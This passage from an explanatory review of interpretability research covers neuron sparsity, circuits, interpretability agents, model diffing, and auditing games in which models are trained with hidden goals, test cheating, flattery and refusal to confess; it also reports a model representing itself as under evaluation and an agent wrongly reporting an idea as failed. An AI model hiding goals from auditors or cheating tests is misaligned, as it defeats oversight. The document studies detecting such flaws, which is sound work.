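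inneratom-ai also questions the 92.2 percent figure itself. In each layer, Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token, which is 7.8 percent. But every layer of the model also has a shared expert, which processes every token, and the team left it untouched. Once the shared expert's neurons count too, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons. That fits a shared expert of 512 neurons:

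(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 0.18

The shared expert doesn't need all of its neurons either. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12 percent of them were enough to stay within the same budget. That is a fairer figure for this model than 7.8 percent, and it is still lower than the figure for any of the Gemma 3 models.

Expert neurons can look more selective than they are. They fire strongly on only a few distinct tokens, but researchers measure them on tokens that the router has already sorted. If the router sent mostly numbers to one expert, every neuron in that expert would look like a number neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The study didn't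 run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the problem may be smaller there.

### Small circuits made of neurons

A model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons to predict text well in general but use only a few hundred for a particular choice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The work comes from Transluce and Stanford, so it is independent of Goodfire's.

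The team used incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", along with versions in which the correct verb form changes. The measure was the difference between the model's scores for the plural and singular verbs. To find the neurons responsible, they estimated each one's influence on this difference:

influence = (change in activation between the two sentences) × (change in the measure per unit of activation)

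They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept those with the most influence and tested them on 40 new pairs. For the test they used two quantities, where "all averaged" means that every neuron stays fixed at its average activation:

faithfulness = (only the circuit working − all averaged) / (full model − all averaged)

completeness = (all but the circuit working − all averaged) / (full model − all averaged)

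Suppose the verb score is 4 in the full model and 0 with all neurons fixed at their averages. If a circuit gives a score of 3.8 when all the other neurons are fixed at their averages, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the score drops to 0.2 when only the circuit's neurons are fixed, its completeness is 0.05. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, since it means the other neurons produce little of the score without the circuit. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

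About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both. That is less than 0.05 percent of the model's 458,752 neurons, although the team counts a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller, and an SAE also reproduces the model's activity imperfectly, leaving an error that nobody can interpret.

Arora and colleagues also explain why earlier work had found neurons so unwieldy. Researchers had measured each MLP's output after the neurons' contributions were added together. Circuits built from the separate neuron activations were about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs. This supports Cammarata's complaint that poor tools made neurons look worse than they were, although the evidence concerns the size of circuits, not the clarity of the neurons in them.

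Even after a circuit of 200 neurons has been found, nobody may understand what those neurons do. A second experiment, in which the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, is more encouraging. The team found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. In both experiments, as in the swapping tests by Huang and colleagues, the useful units were groups of neurons, so an accurate description of each neuron may still not explain the model's answer.

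Shone and Dunlap, in the Anthropic Fellows programme, have also independently studied neurons' effects on the model's output, including which words each neuron promotes. That could supply what Goodfire's simulation test leaves out. The description of their "John" neuron, for example, omits the name. A description like that could do well in a simulation and still be useless to someone trying to learn why the model wrote "John".

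### The critics and the replies

The essay got a lot of attention. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, according to *Media Monitor*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the claim, which makes outside checks more valuable.

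According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Calling it little more than a hunch was fair in October, when the main evidence for language models was a preliminary audit with flexible criteria. It has been less fair since November, because Tigges and colleagues have tested descriptions in four ways, and any of the tests could have failed. Potts's second criticism still stands, because good descriptions of separate neurons don't explain how large groups of them produce an answer.

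Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things. Cammarata's is the share of neuron poles that have one main job, while Hilton's is the share researchers understand of everything that goes on inside the model, including how its parts work together. Someone could know the job of every neuron and still understand very little of the whole. There is no agreed way to measure that kind of understanding, so the 0.01 percent is best read as an expert's impression that very little is known.

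Cammarata has conceded part of this, saying in the *Media Monitor* account that some people have taken the claims too far, that the good news has limits and is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If they matter a great deal, Hilton's objection is the important one, and a complete set of neuron descriptions would be only a starting point.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. According to the International Business Times, he also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. That criticism is hard to dismiss, because a neuron that covers "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" is less readable to someone who has only a list of passages than to someone who knows how it developed. Cammarata replies that not much depends on where one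 draws the line between one job and several, and that it matters more why things share a neuron. This is a reasonable view of how networks learn, but it is less satisfactory for a developer who wants to know whether to trust a neuron's label, since what the label has to include depends on that line.

The results may not carry over to the models and situations that people most want to understand. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but all of the sparsity figures in the companion paper come from one much smaller model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether the methods work on the leading companies' closed models, but thinks some of the methods probably do. The post also notes that the original purpose of this research was to explain and anticipate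 harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

The 90 percent claim is easier to settle. Someone outside Goodfire could draw neuron poles at random, decide in advance what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still count, and test the descriptions on near-misses and on firings they don't cover. Reporting the result at several thresholds would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definition. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the claim.

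## Explaining behaviours: circuits, fine-tuning and hidden goals

Even an accurate label for every unit would not explain why a model gives a particular answer. For example, GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, researchers traced this answer to a circuit of attention heads. Some of those heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence, so "copies names" is a correct label for them, but it doesn't explain why they copy "Mary" rather than "John". In the published account, other heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and a third group uses this to make the copying heads attend less to the repeated name.

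To explain the behaviour, a researcher has to find the units that matter for the task and work out how they affect one another. The explanation should also predict something about the whole model. Here, switching off the heads that turn attention away from "John" should make the model answer "John" more often.

Programs can already do much of the work of finding the units. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice of a verb. OpenAI similarly ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to study a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. The researchers collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts and estimated how much more each latent contributed to the misaligned ones. As a separate check, they steered the model with high-ranking latents and graded its new answers.

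### An agent on six published circuits

Describing what each part of a circuit does is harder to automate. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave this job to an agent. They took six circuits from earlier papers and told the agent which components belonged to each, so it only had to explain them:

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
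|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient ("Mary") | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Give an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Name an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Say which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and had four tools. The first returned the tokens a head attends to, and the second returned the words that a component's output promotes. The third, activation patching, replaced a component's output with its output on a different prompt and showed how the next-word probabilities changed. The fourth numbered the tokens in a prompt so that the agent could use the other tools at the right position.

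The agent studied each component separately. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and tested them, often on sentences it had written itself. Claude then grouped the components by function, without running new experiments.

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is one of the model's name-copying heads. The agent saw that the head put more than 80 percent of its attention on the recipient's name in the first three example sentences. It then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that name, but that this doesn't work for companies. Patching the head lowered the probability of the right name by 8 to 16 percentage points. The agent also wrote that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

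GPT-5 scored the descriptions by matching each one to a published description for that circuit. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. Its descriptions often matched the published ones, but a one-pass baseline did about as well. In the baseline, Claude received the output of the same tools on ten prompts and wrote each description without further experiments.

The experiments may have added little, but the test could easily have missed an improvement. GPT-5 chose among only two to seven descriptions per circuit. With two, as in the end-year task, a random guess would be right half the time. The test also gave no extra credit for describing where a head stops working, as the description about companies does.

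The tools were also poorly suited to showing how components interact. Patching measured only the effect on the final prediction, so the agent could not measure one head's effect on another. As a result, the agent credited the name-copying head with working out who isn't acting, whereas in the published account the head relies on earlier heads for that.

### What a match with published work is worth

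Haklay and colleagues also found problems in the published descriptions. One head in the Pythia circuit was labelled a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the team checked 150 passages of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of them. The label is therefore incomplete, and an agent could lose marks for correctly reporting the exceptions. Still, 42 percent is far more than would be expected from a head with no preference on long passages, and the head may be more regular in the sentences the label came from.

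The box circuit has a similar problem. Its discoverers had described 40 of its heads as fetching the object in the box named in the question. Over 500 examples, one of these heads attended most to the correct object 90 percent of the time, but another did so only 17 percent of the time. The second head's output most strongly promoted a wrong object from the prompt in 66 percent of cases.

A system can also match the published answer by recalling it. When the team asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the "Mary" circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their functions. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall much of the circuit. Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and neither system reproduced the published answer perfectly, so readers of the results would have had little reason to suspect recall. Asked about the box circuit,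 Claude replied that it didn't know the published work, but it guessed a broadly similar mechanism from a single example.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the team mixed scrambled results into the evidence for the "Mary" circuit:

evidence shown = (1 − α) × real results + α × scrambled results

Accuracy hardly changed at lower values of α and fell sharply above 0.7, for both the agent and the one-pass baseline. If Claude had only been reciting the paper, the scrambling should have made no difference, so it must have been using the evidence.

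The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory or recovered the real pattern. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right name, and scrambling moves that weight to a random word. At α = 0.6, the right name would still get about 0.32 in every prompt, while the other 0.48 would go to a different word each time, so Claude could find the name by comparing several prompts. An unpublished circuit would be a cleaner test, though Claude could still guess how it works.

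Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The team exchanged the weights that determine where a head looks (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what it passes on (OV). They measured the change in the next-token probabilities by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

distance between two heads = ½ × (√JSD after the KQ swap + √JSD after the OV swap)

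A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the head is closer on average to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores over all heads for the five circuits made only of attention heads, with the best run in brackets.

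| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Recipient, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronym | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Colour | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

Both systems did better than chance, and the agent again had no clear advantage. Results varied a lot between runs, so a practical use of the score is to pick the most coherent grouping from several runs. In four of the five circuits, more coherent groupings tended to agree better with the published ones. Even the published groups scored no higher than 0.21, which suggests that heads don't divide neatly into groups with one function each.

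The score depends only on how the agent groups the heads, so an agent that grouped them correctly but described their function wrongly would score just as well. The measure also takes the circuit as given, although more than one circuit may fit the same behaviour.

### Working out what fine-tuning changed

Researchers can avoid unreliable answer keys by fine-tuning a model themselves, which means training it further, usually on a smaller set of data. Because they choose the data, they know what an explanation of the change should include. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could work out the purpose of the fine-tuning without seeing the data.

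Their method, the activation difference lens, compares the fine-tuned model with the original on 10,000 passages of ordinary text:

difference at token j = average of (fine-tuned model's activity − original model's activity)

The team took this difference in the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. They translated it into words and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model as it answered 20 everyday requests.

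The results often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data, even though the passages were unrelated to it. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. The words for its difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the team asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced "a cozy cat coffee for the cat".

The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on documents containing false facts, and six on bad advice about medicine, investment or extreme sports. Another six played a game that required them to hide a word, and the last was the cat model. An agent running on GPT-5 received the lens results and could send up to five prompts to both versions of the model. The chat-only agents instead received unsteered answers to the same 20 requests, and one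 of them could send up to 50 prompts.

Another model graded the agents' explanations from 1 to 5. For a model with false facts about baking, an explanation had to name the subject to get a 2 and include specific claims, such as baking at 450 degrees, to score higher.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Broad purpose found (grade 2 or more) | Details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
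| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helped more than extra prompts did. Minder and colleagues describe the gain on details as more than 30-fold, but the 29-point difference is more informative because the baseline was so close to zero. Even with the lens, the agent missed most of the details for more than half of the models.

The success also depends on how narrow the fine-tuning was. When every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time, even at the start of unrelated text. To check this, the team removed the change along the difference direction in three small models. All three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the models had overfit.

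Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged above grade 2, although some of the models also learned the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The 91 percent figure is therefore a good estimate for models with one narrow addition, but probably far too high for the changes a company makes when training a commercial model.

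A later paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, argues that comparisons of this kind fail to isolate the unusual behaviours that auditors look for. One method it proposes keeps only the single strongest pattern in the change to each weight matrix. Another exaggerates the differences between the two models' next-word predictions and needs no access to the weights.

### Searching for a planted goal

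An auditor may not know whether a model has a flaw, and the model may hide it. Researchers simulate this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret goal or bad habit, and an auditor who hasn't been told what it is tries to find it. Because researchers planted the flaw, they know the correct answer and can count successes. Human auditors can play each game only once, but researchers can rerun an agent from the same starting point as often as they like and compare its success with different tools.

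In the best-studied game, Anthropic researchers invented an academic paper about 52 biases of reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers trained a version of Claude on documents about this paper, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and hide its reason for doing so. An auditor wins by finding the common cause of these behaviours. Three human teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded, and a fourth team with only chat access failed.

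In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect SAE latents. A single agent won only 13 percent of the time and tended to fix on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. The team had used this game while developing the agent, so these figures may overstate its ability.

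If ten independent agents each had a 13 percent chance of finding the goal, at least one would find it about 75 percent of the time. But someone auditing a real model would still have to tell which of the ten reports was right.

SAEs had helped in that study only when their training data included the invented documents. They may therefore have worked mainly as a way of searching for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that could find the goal in the model's internal activity without that help. Their natural language autoencoder describes activity h in words, z, and learns to do this by minimising the average squared error of the activity it rebuilds from those words:

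error = average of ‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

The rebuilt activity captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the original. But the descriptions often get details wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training, even as the rebuilt activity became more accurate. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred over several tokens.

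For the game, the team trained the autoencoder and an SAE on generic text. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE revealed latents for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

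This is good evidence that the autoencoder can reveal something other methods miss, though it still failed at least 85 percent of the time. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. It also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the model's training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training, because they found the invented paper almost immediately.

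The team also benefited from using a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced descriptions of specific biases, but none that mentioned reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to try several layers.

Testing such tools on one model with one secret can't show how well they work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 target models built from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and cheating on coding tests. They trained each behaviour into some models with documents that describe it and into others with chats that demonstrate it. They also trained every model not to confess, using a milder or a stricter method.

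The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which tried each target 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 targets |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper that writes varied texts for the target to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Helper that makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
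| Helper that supplies the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helpers in the table are AI models that write many different prompts, and none needs access to the target's internal activity. The team also tested five internal tools, including SAE latents, honesty steering and a model trained to answer questions about that activity. On the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

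The average for the easiest targets includes honesty steering, which did 11 points worse than chat alone. The other four internal tools average about 51 percent, which is a larger gain over chat alone, but the text-continuation helper reached 86.6 percent on the same targets.

Sheshadri and colleagues call part of the problem a tool-to-agent gap, because an agent can fail to reach the right answer even when a tool gives it useful evidence. On one target that was sceptical of AI regulation, SAE latents about AI governance led the agent to ask the right questions, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. On the target that cheated on coding tests, the SAE showed a latent for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering misled the agent because steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have.

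Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. Different tools may also explain why Minder and colleagues saw a much larger benefit. Their lens compares a fine-tuned model with its original version, while the internal tools in *AuditBench* examine only the fine-tuned model. A company auditing its own model usually has the earlier version, so it is realistic to include this comparison.

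*AuditBench* doesn't measure false alarms well, because every target has a planted flaw and the agent isn't penalised for wrong guesses. Anthropic has designed a blind audit that addresses this. A person working with an auditing agent must identify which of five models are saboteurs, and two of the five are harmless controls.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

When a behaviour arises in ordinary training, researchers have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. Its cause may be spread over many training examples, and the company that trained the model may not know that the behaviour exists. Planted flaws aren't a safe substitute, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually readable traces. Training a model not to disclose a planted flaw makes it harder to audit, but nobody knows whether the hidden flaw then resembles one that arose naturally.

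Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained descriptions from these conversations that referred to the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began. In one conversation, the only obvious cue was the word "vodka". However, the references to Russian appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed it to "champagne".

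The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. This is strong support for the explanation, because it led to a correct prediction about something outside the model. But the case was selected because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often such descriptions yield nothing useful.

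Often there is no outside record to check. The same descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 represented itself as being under evaluation on 26 percent of the problems in a well-known coding test, even when its written answers gave no sign of this. The team could only check that the measure moved as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards representing a test, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but they don't establish that 26 percent is the right figure.

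*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, an Anthropic study, uses new experiments in place of known correct answers. A screening step finds an odd behaviour and turns it into a question. An agent then edits the prompt in different ways, and a program measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 responses to each version. The explanation summarises these results.

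The experiments can also test other explanations, because an agent that understands the behaviour should be able to predict the effect of each edit. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity predicted the results no better than agents that had only read the conversation.

This result is discouraging for the internal tools, but the measurements are fairly coarse. If a behaviour occurs in about half of the responses, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points between two sets of 30 responses could easily be due to chance. The test also measures only how well an agent predicts which changes to a prompt alter the behaviour. An agent can often predict this from the text alone, so a correct account of the mechanism inside the model might not improve its score.

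## Automated research on sparse autoencoders, and the errors that search adds

The agents described so far studied units that people had picked out or trained beforehand. An agent can also search for a better way to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so that they learn better latents. The result is a new training method rather than a statement about a neuron or a behaviour. Researchers can't check the method directly on a language model, because nobody knows which features a real model has. In the best-documented case, they used a synthetic model, a program that produces artificial activity from a list of known features, which let them score every SAE exactly.

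Because no person has to judge the results, the agent can try one idea after another overnight. But if it tries hundreds of ideas, some will score well by luck or work only on that one test.

### A model with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built the synthetic model. Its standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To produce one example, the program picks which features are active (34 on average), gives each a strength and adds them up:

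activity = sum of (strength × direction) over the active features + a constant

The SAE receives only the resulting 768 numbers. The features overlap because there are far more directions than dimensions, as is also the case in language models according to the superposition hypothesis. The program makes some features much more common than others and adds weak correlations between them. It arranges 10,880 of them in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is. It is as if "golden retriever" could occur only with "dog", and "dog" never with "bird".

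The benchmark has two main scores. For F1, a program matches each latent to the true feature with the closest direction and treats the latent as a detector of that feature. It then computes F1 from the hits, false alarms and misses, and averages over all latents. For the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the program pairs latents and features one to one, in the way that gives the best total match:

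MCC = average over pairs of |cosine of the angle between the latent's direction and the feature's|

F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times, and MCC measures whether their directions match those of the features. Both have a maximum of 1. If the angle between latent and feature were the same for every matched pair, an MCC of 0.78 would mean an angle of about 39 degrees. Neither score requires an SAE to find every feature. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features have no latent of their own.

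Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five SAE designs. The best was the Matryoshka SAE, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the activity on their own, then a larger group containing them, and so on up to the full set. It reached an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. For comparison, they trained supervised probes, simple classifiers that learn each feature from labelled examples, which averaged an F1 of 0.97. An SAE gets no labels, so the probes' score looked like the highest an SAE could reach.

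### Two days of research sprints

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (March 2026) describes giving this benchmark to Claude Opus 4.6. The setup consisted of a server, a file describing the task, and a loop that repeatedly prompted Claude to follow the file. In each research sprint, Claude came up with an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and wrote a report. A training run took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Chanin steered the work a little by adding ideas to the file or removing them.

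F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. When Chanin trained only the SAE's decoder and supplied the correct feature activations, MCC was about 0.87. If that is the practical limit for 4,096 latents, Claude closed two thirds of the gap between the starting MCC and the limit.

Five changes produced the gain:

| Change | Where the idea came from |
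|---|---|
| Allow more active latents early in training, then reduce the number steadily | An unused option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Stop the intermediate Matryoshka groups from influencing the smaller groups inside them, so that only the full set does | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from Chanin |
| Correct the encoder's first guess with a second look at the input | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
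| Give slightly more weight to examples the SAE reconstructs badly | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Order the latents by how often they fire before forming the Matryoshka groups | Chanin |

The second look impressed Chanin most, and added a few percentage points. An ordinary SAE encoder scores all latents at once, so a latent can get a high score merely because its direction overlaps with that of a feature that really is present. Claude found *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, a paper from 2010 about an algorithm called LISTA, which refines such scores in repeated steps. Claude turned one step of it into an SAE encoder:

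new score = first score + 0.3 × encoder's score for whatever the first reconstruction got wrong

A made-up case with three latents shows why this helps. Their directions are P = (1, 0, 0), Q = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and R = (0, 0, 1). For simplicity, the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with the input, and the SAE keeps the two highest scores. The input contains P at strength 5 and R at strength 2.5, so it is (5, 0, 2.5).

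| Latent | Really present | First score | Correction | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | 5 | 0.3 × −1.8 = −0.54 | 4.46 |
| Q | no | 3 | 0.3 × −3 = −0.9 | 2.1 |
| R | yes | 2.5 | 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 | 3.25 |

The first pass picks P and Q, because Q overlaps with P. Their sum is (6.8, 2.4, 0), which differs from the input by (−1.8, −2.4, 2.5). That error lowers Q's score and raises R's, so the second pass correctly picks P and R.

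Chanin had never heard of LISTA, but thinks using it might be obvious to someone who knew both SAEs and the older literature. A commenter replied that researchers had already tried such algorithms in 2024, including a relative of LISTA. So Claude's contribution was to find a neglected method, adapt it and show that it worked on this benchmark. The change based on the paper on rare concepts brought only a very minor improvement, and the other three changes started from Chanin's code or suggestions.

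Bart Bussmann, the lead author of the paper that introduced Matryoshka SAEs, had run a similar experiment two weeks earlier. In a comment on Chanin's post, Bussmann reports that a group of Claude agents reached an F1 of 0.989 by another route, which they called leave-one-out refinement. After the SAE has chosen its latents, a program asks of each one whether removing it would hurt the reconstruction:

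leave-one-out score = (input − reconstruction without this latent) · latent's direction

The program switches off any latent whose score falls below a threshold. In the example above, P scores 3.2 after the first pass and stays on, while Q scores 0 and is switched off. Unlike Claude's encoder, this step can't add the missing R. It removes about a third of the active latents and needs no new training.

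Bussmann's result also shows that 0.97 was not an upper limit. A probe's output for each feature depends on one weighted sum of the input, while the leave-one-out step accounts for what the other latents already explain. Both searches ended up correcting the encoder's initial estimate, which suggests that this estimate is a weak point of SAEs on this benchmark.

### What Claude got wrong

In one sprint, a bug in Claude's code meant that the experiment didn't test the idea, but Claude concluded that the idea didn't work. Claude found the mistake and repeated the sprint only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Tan and colleagues saw agents similarly misread their own measurements when searching for latents. In a loop, such an error can last longer, because nobody has a reason to go back to an idea that was reported as a failure. With a false success, later sprints build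 on the result, so someone may notice when it fails to hold up. One easy safeguard would be to deliberately make a change that should ruin the score, and check that it does.

Chanin also found that Claude kept building on the first things that worked and needed a push to try anything very different. Chanin suggests hiding the earlier sprints from Claude, or separating the search for ideas from the experiments. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Sakana AI with a similar option, which clears the agents' accumulated notes at intervals and carries only the best program forward.

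### Whether the gains carry over to real models

Chanin has not been able to show that the changes help on real language models. The encoder seemed to break there with the 0.3 setting, and with smaller settings Chanin couldn't distinguish any effect from noise. Chanin thinks ordering latents by frequency is almost certainly an improvement, but proving it would require training many more SAEs.

The usual benchmark for SAEs trained on real models is SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations released with results for more than 200 SAEs. Its scores are noisy, so a fair comparison needs several training runs at several levels of sparsity. Testing one design change this way can easily cost more than $1,000. Even then, the results often conflicted, with one score, TPP, rising while another, SCR, fell.

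Two months later, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the suite's measures and found out why. The audit first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. From the spread s of the five scores, Chanin worked out how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is likely to be real:

smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.9 × s

| Measure | What it tests | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
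|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | Whether five latents are enough to recognise a property of text, over 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a language model can predict a latent's firing from its label | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | Whether removing latents corrects a deliberately biased classifier | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | 0.094 | 0.083 |

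With this version of TPP, a single comparison between two SAEs is meaningful only if one scores nearly twice as high as the other. TPP and SCR also failed in ways that averaging cannot fix. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On the synthetic benchmark, a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. The conflict between TPP and SCR in Chanin's earlier tests is therefore almost no evidence for or against Claude's changes.

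Even the better measures are unreliable for small differences, and most differences a search produces are small. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants by more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant scored best with each seed.

Reconstruction error would probably be a bad target for a search on real models, even though it takes little compute to measure and is much more stable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested an SAE with a more elaborate encoder, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. It had the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor F1 and MCC. When they increased the overlap between features, its reconstruction improved while its match to the true features got worse.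 Claude's encoder behaved similarly if it made more than three extra passes over the input. Lange and colleagues also report that a richer SAE encoder reduced reconstruction error but did worse on a measure that perturbs features. A flexible encoder can use accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct the activity without finding the features behind it.

### Why the best of many results looks too good

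Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to an SAE, all of them useless, and every score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Some changes get lucky, and the luckiest will look about 0.025 better than the original. With more attempts, the best one looks better still:

| Useless variants tried | Apparent lead of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 |

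When a search keeps the best of many noisy scores, that score tends to overestimate the true result, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of attempts, but an agent that runs for a week can make far more attempts than a person would, and each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next.

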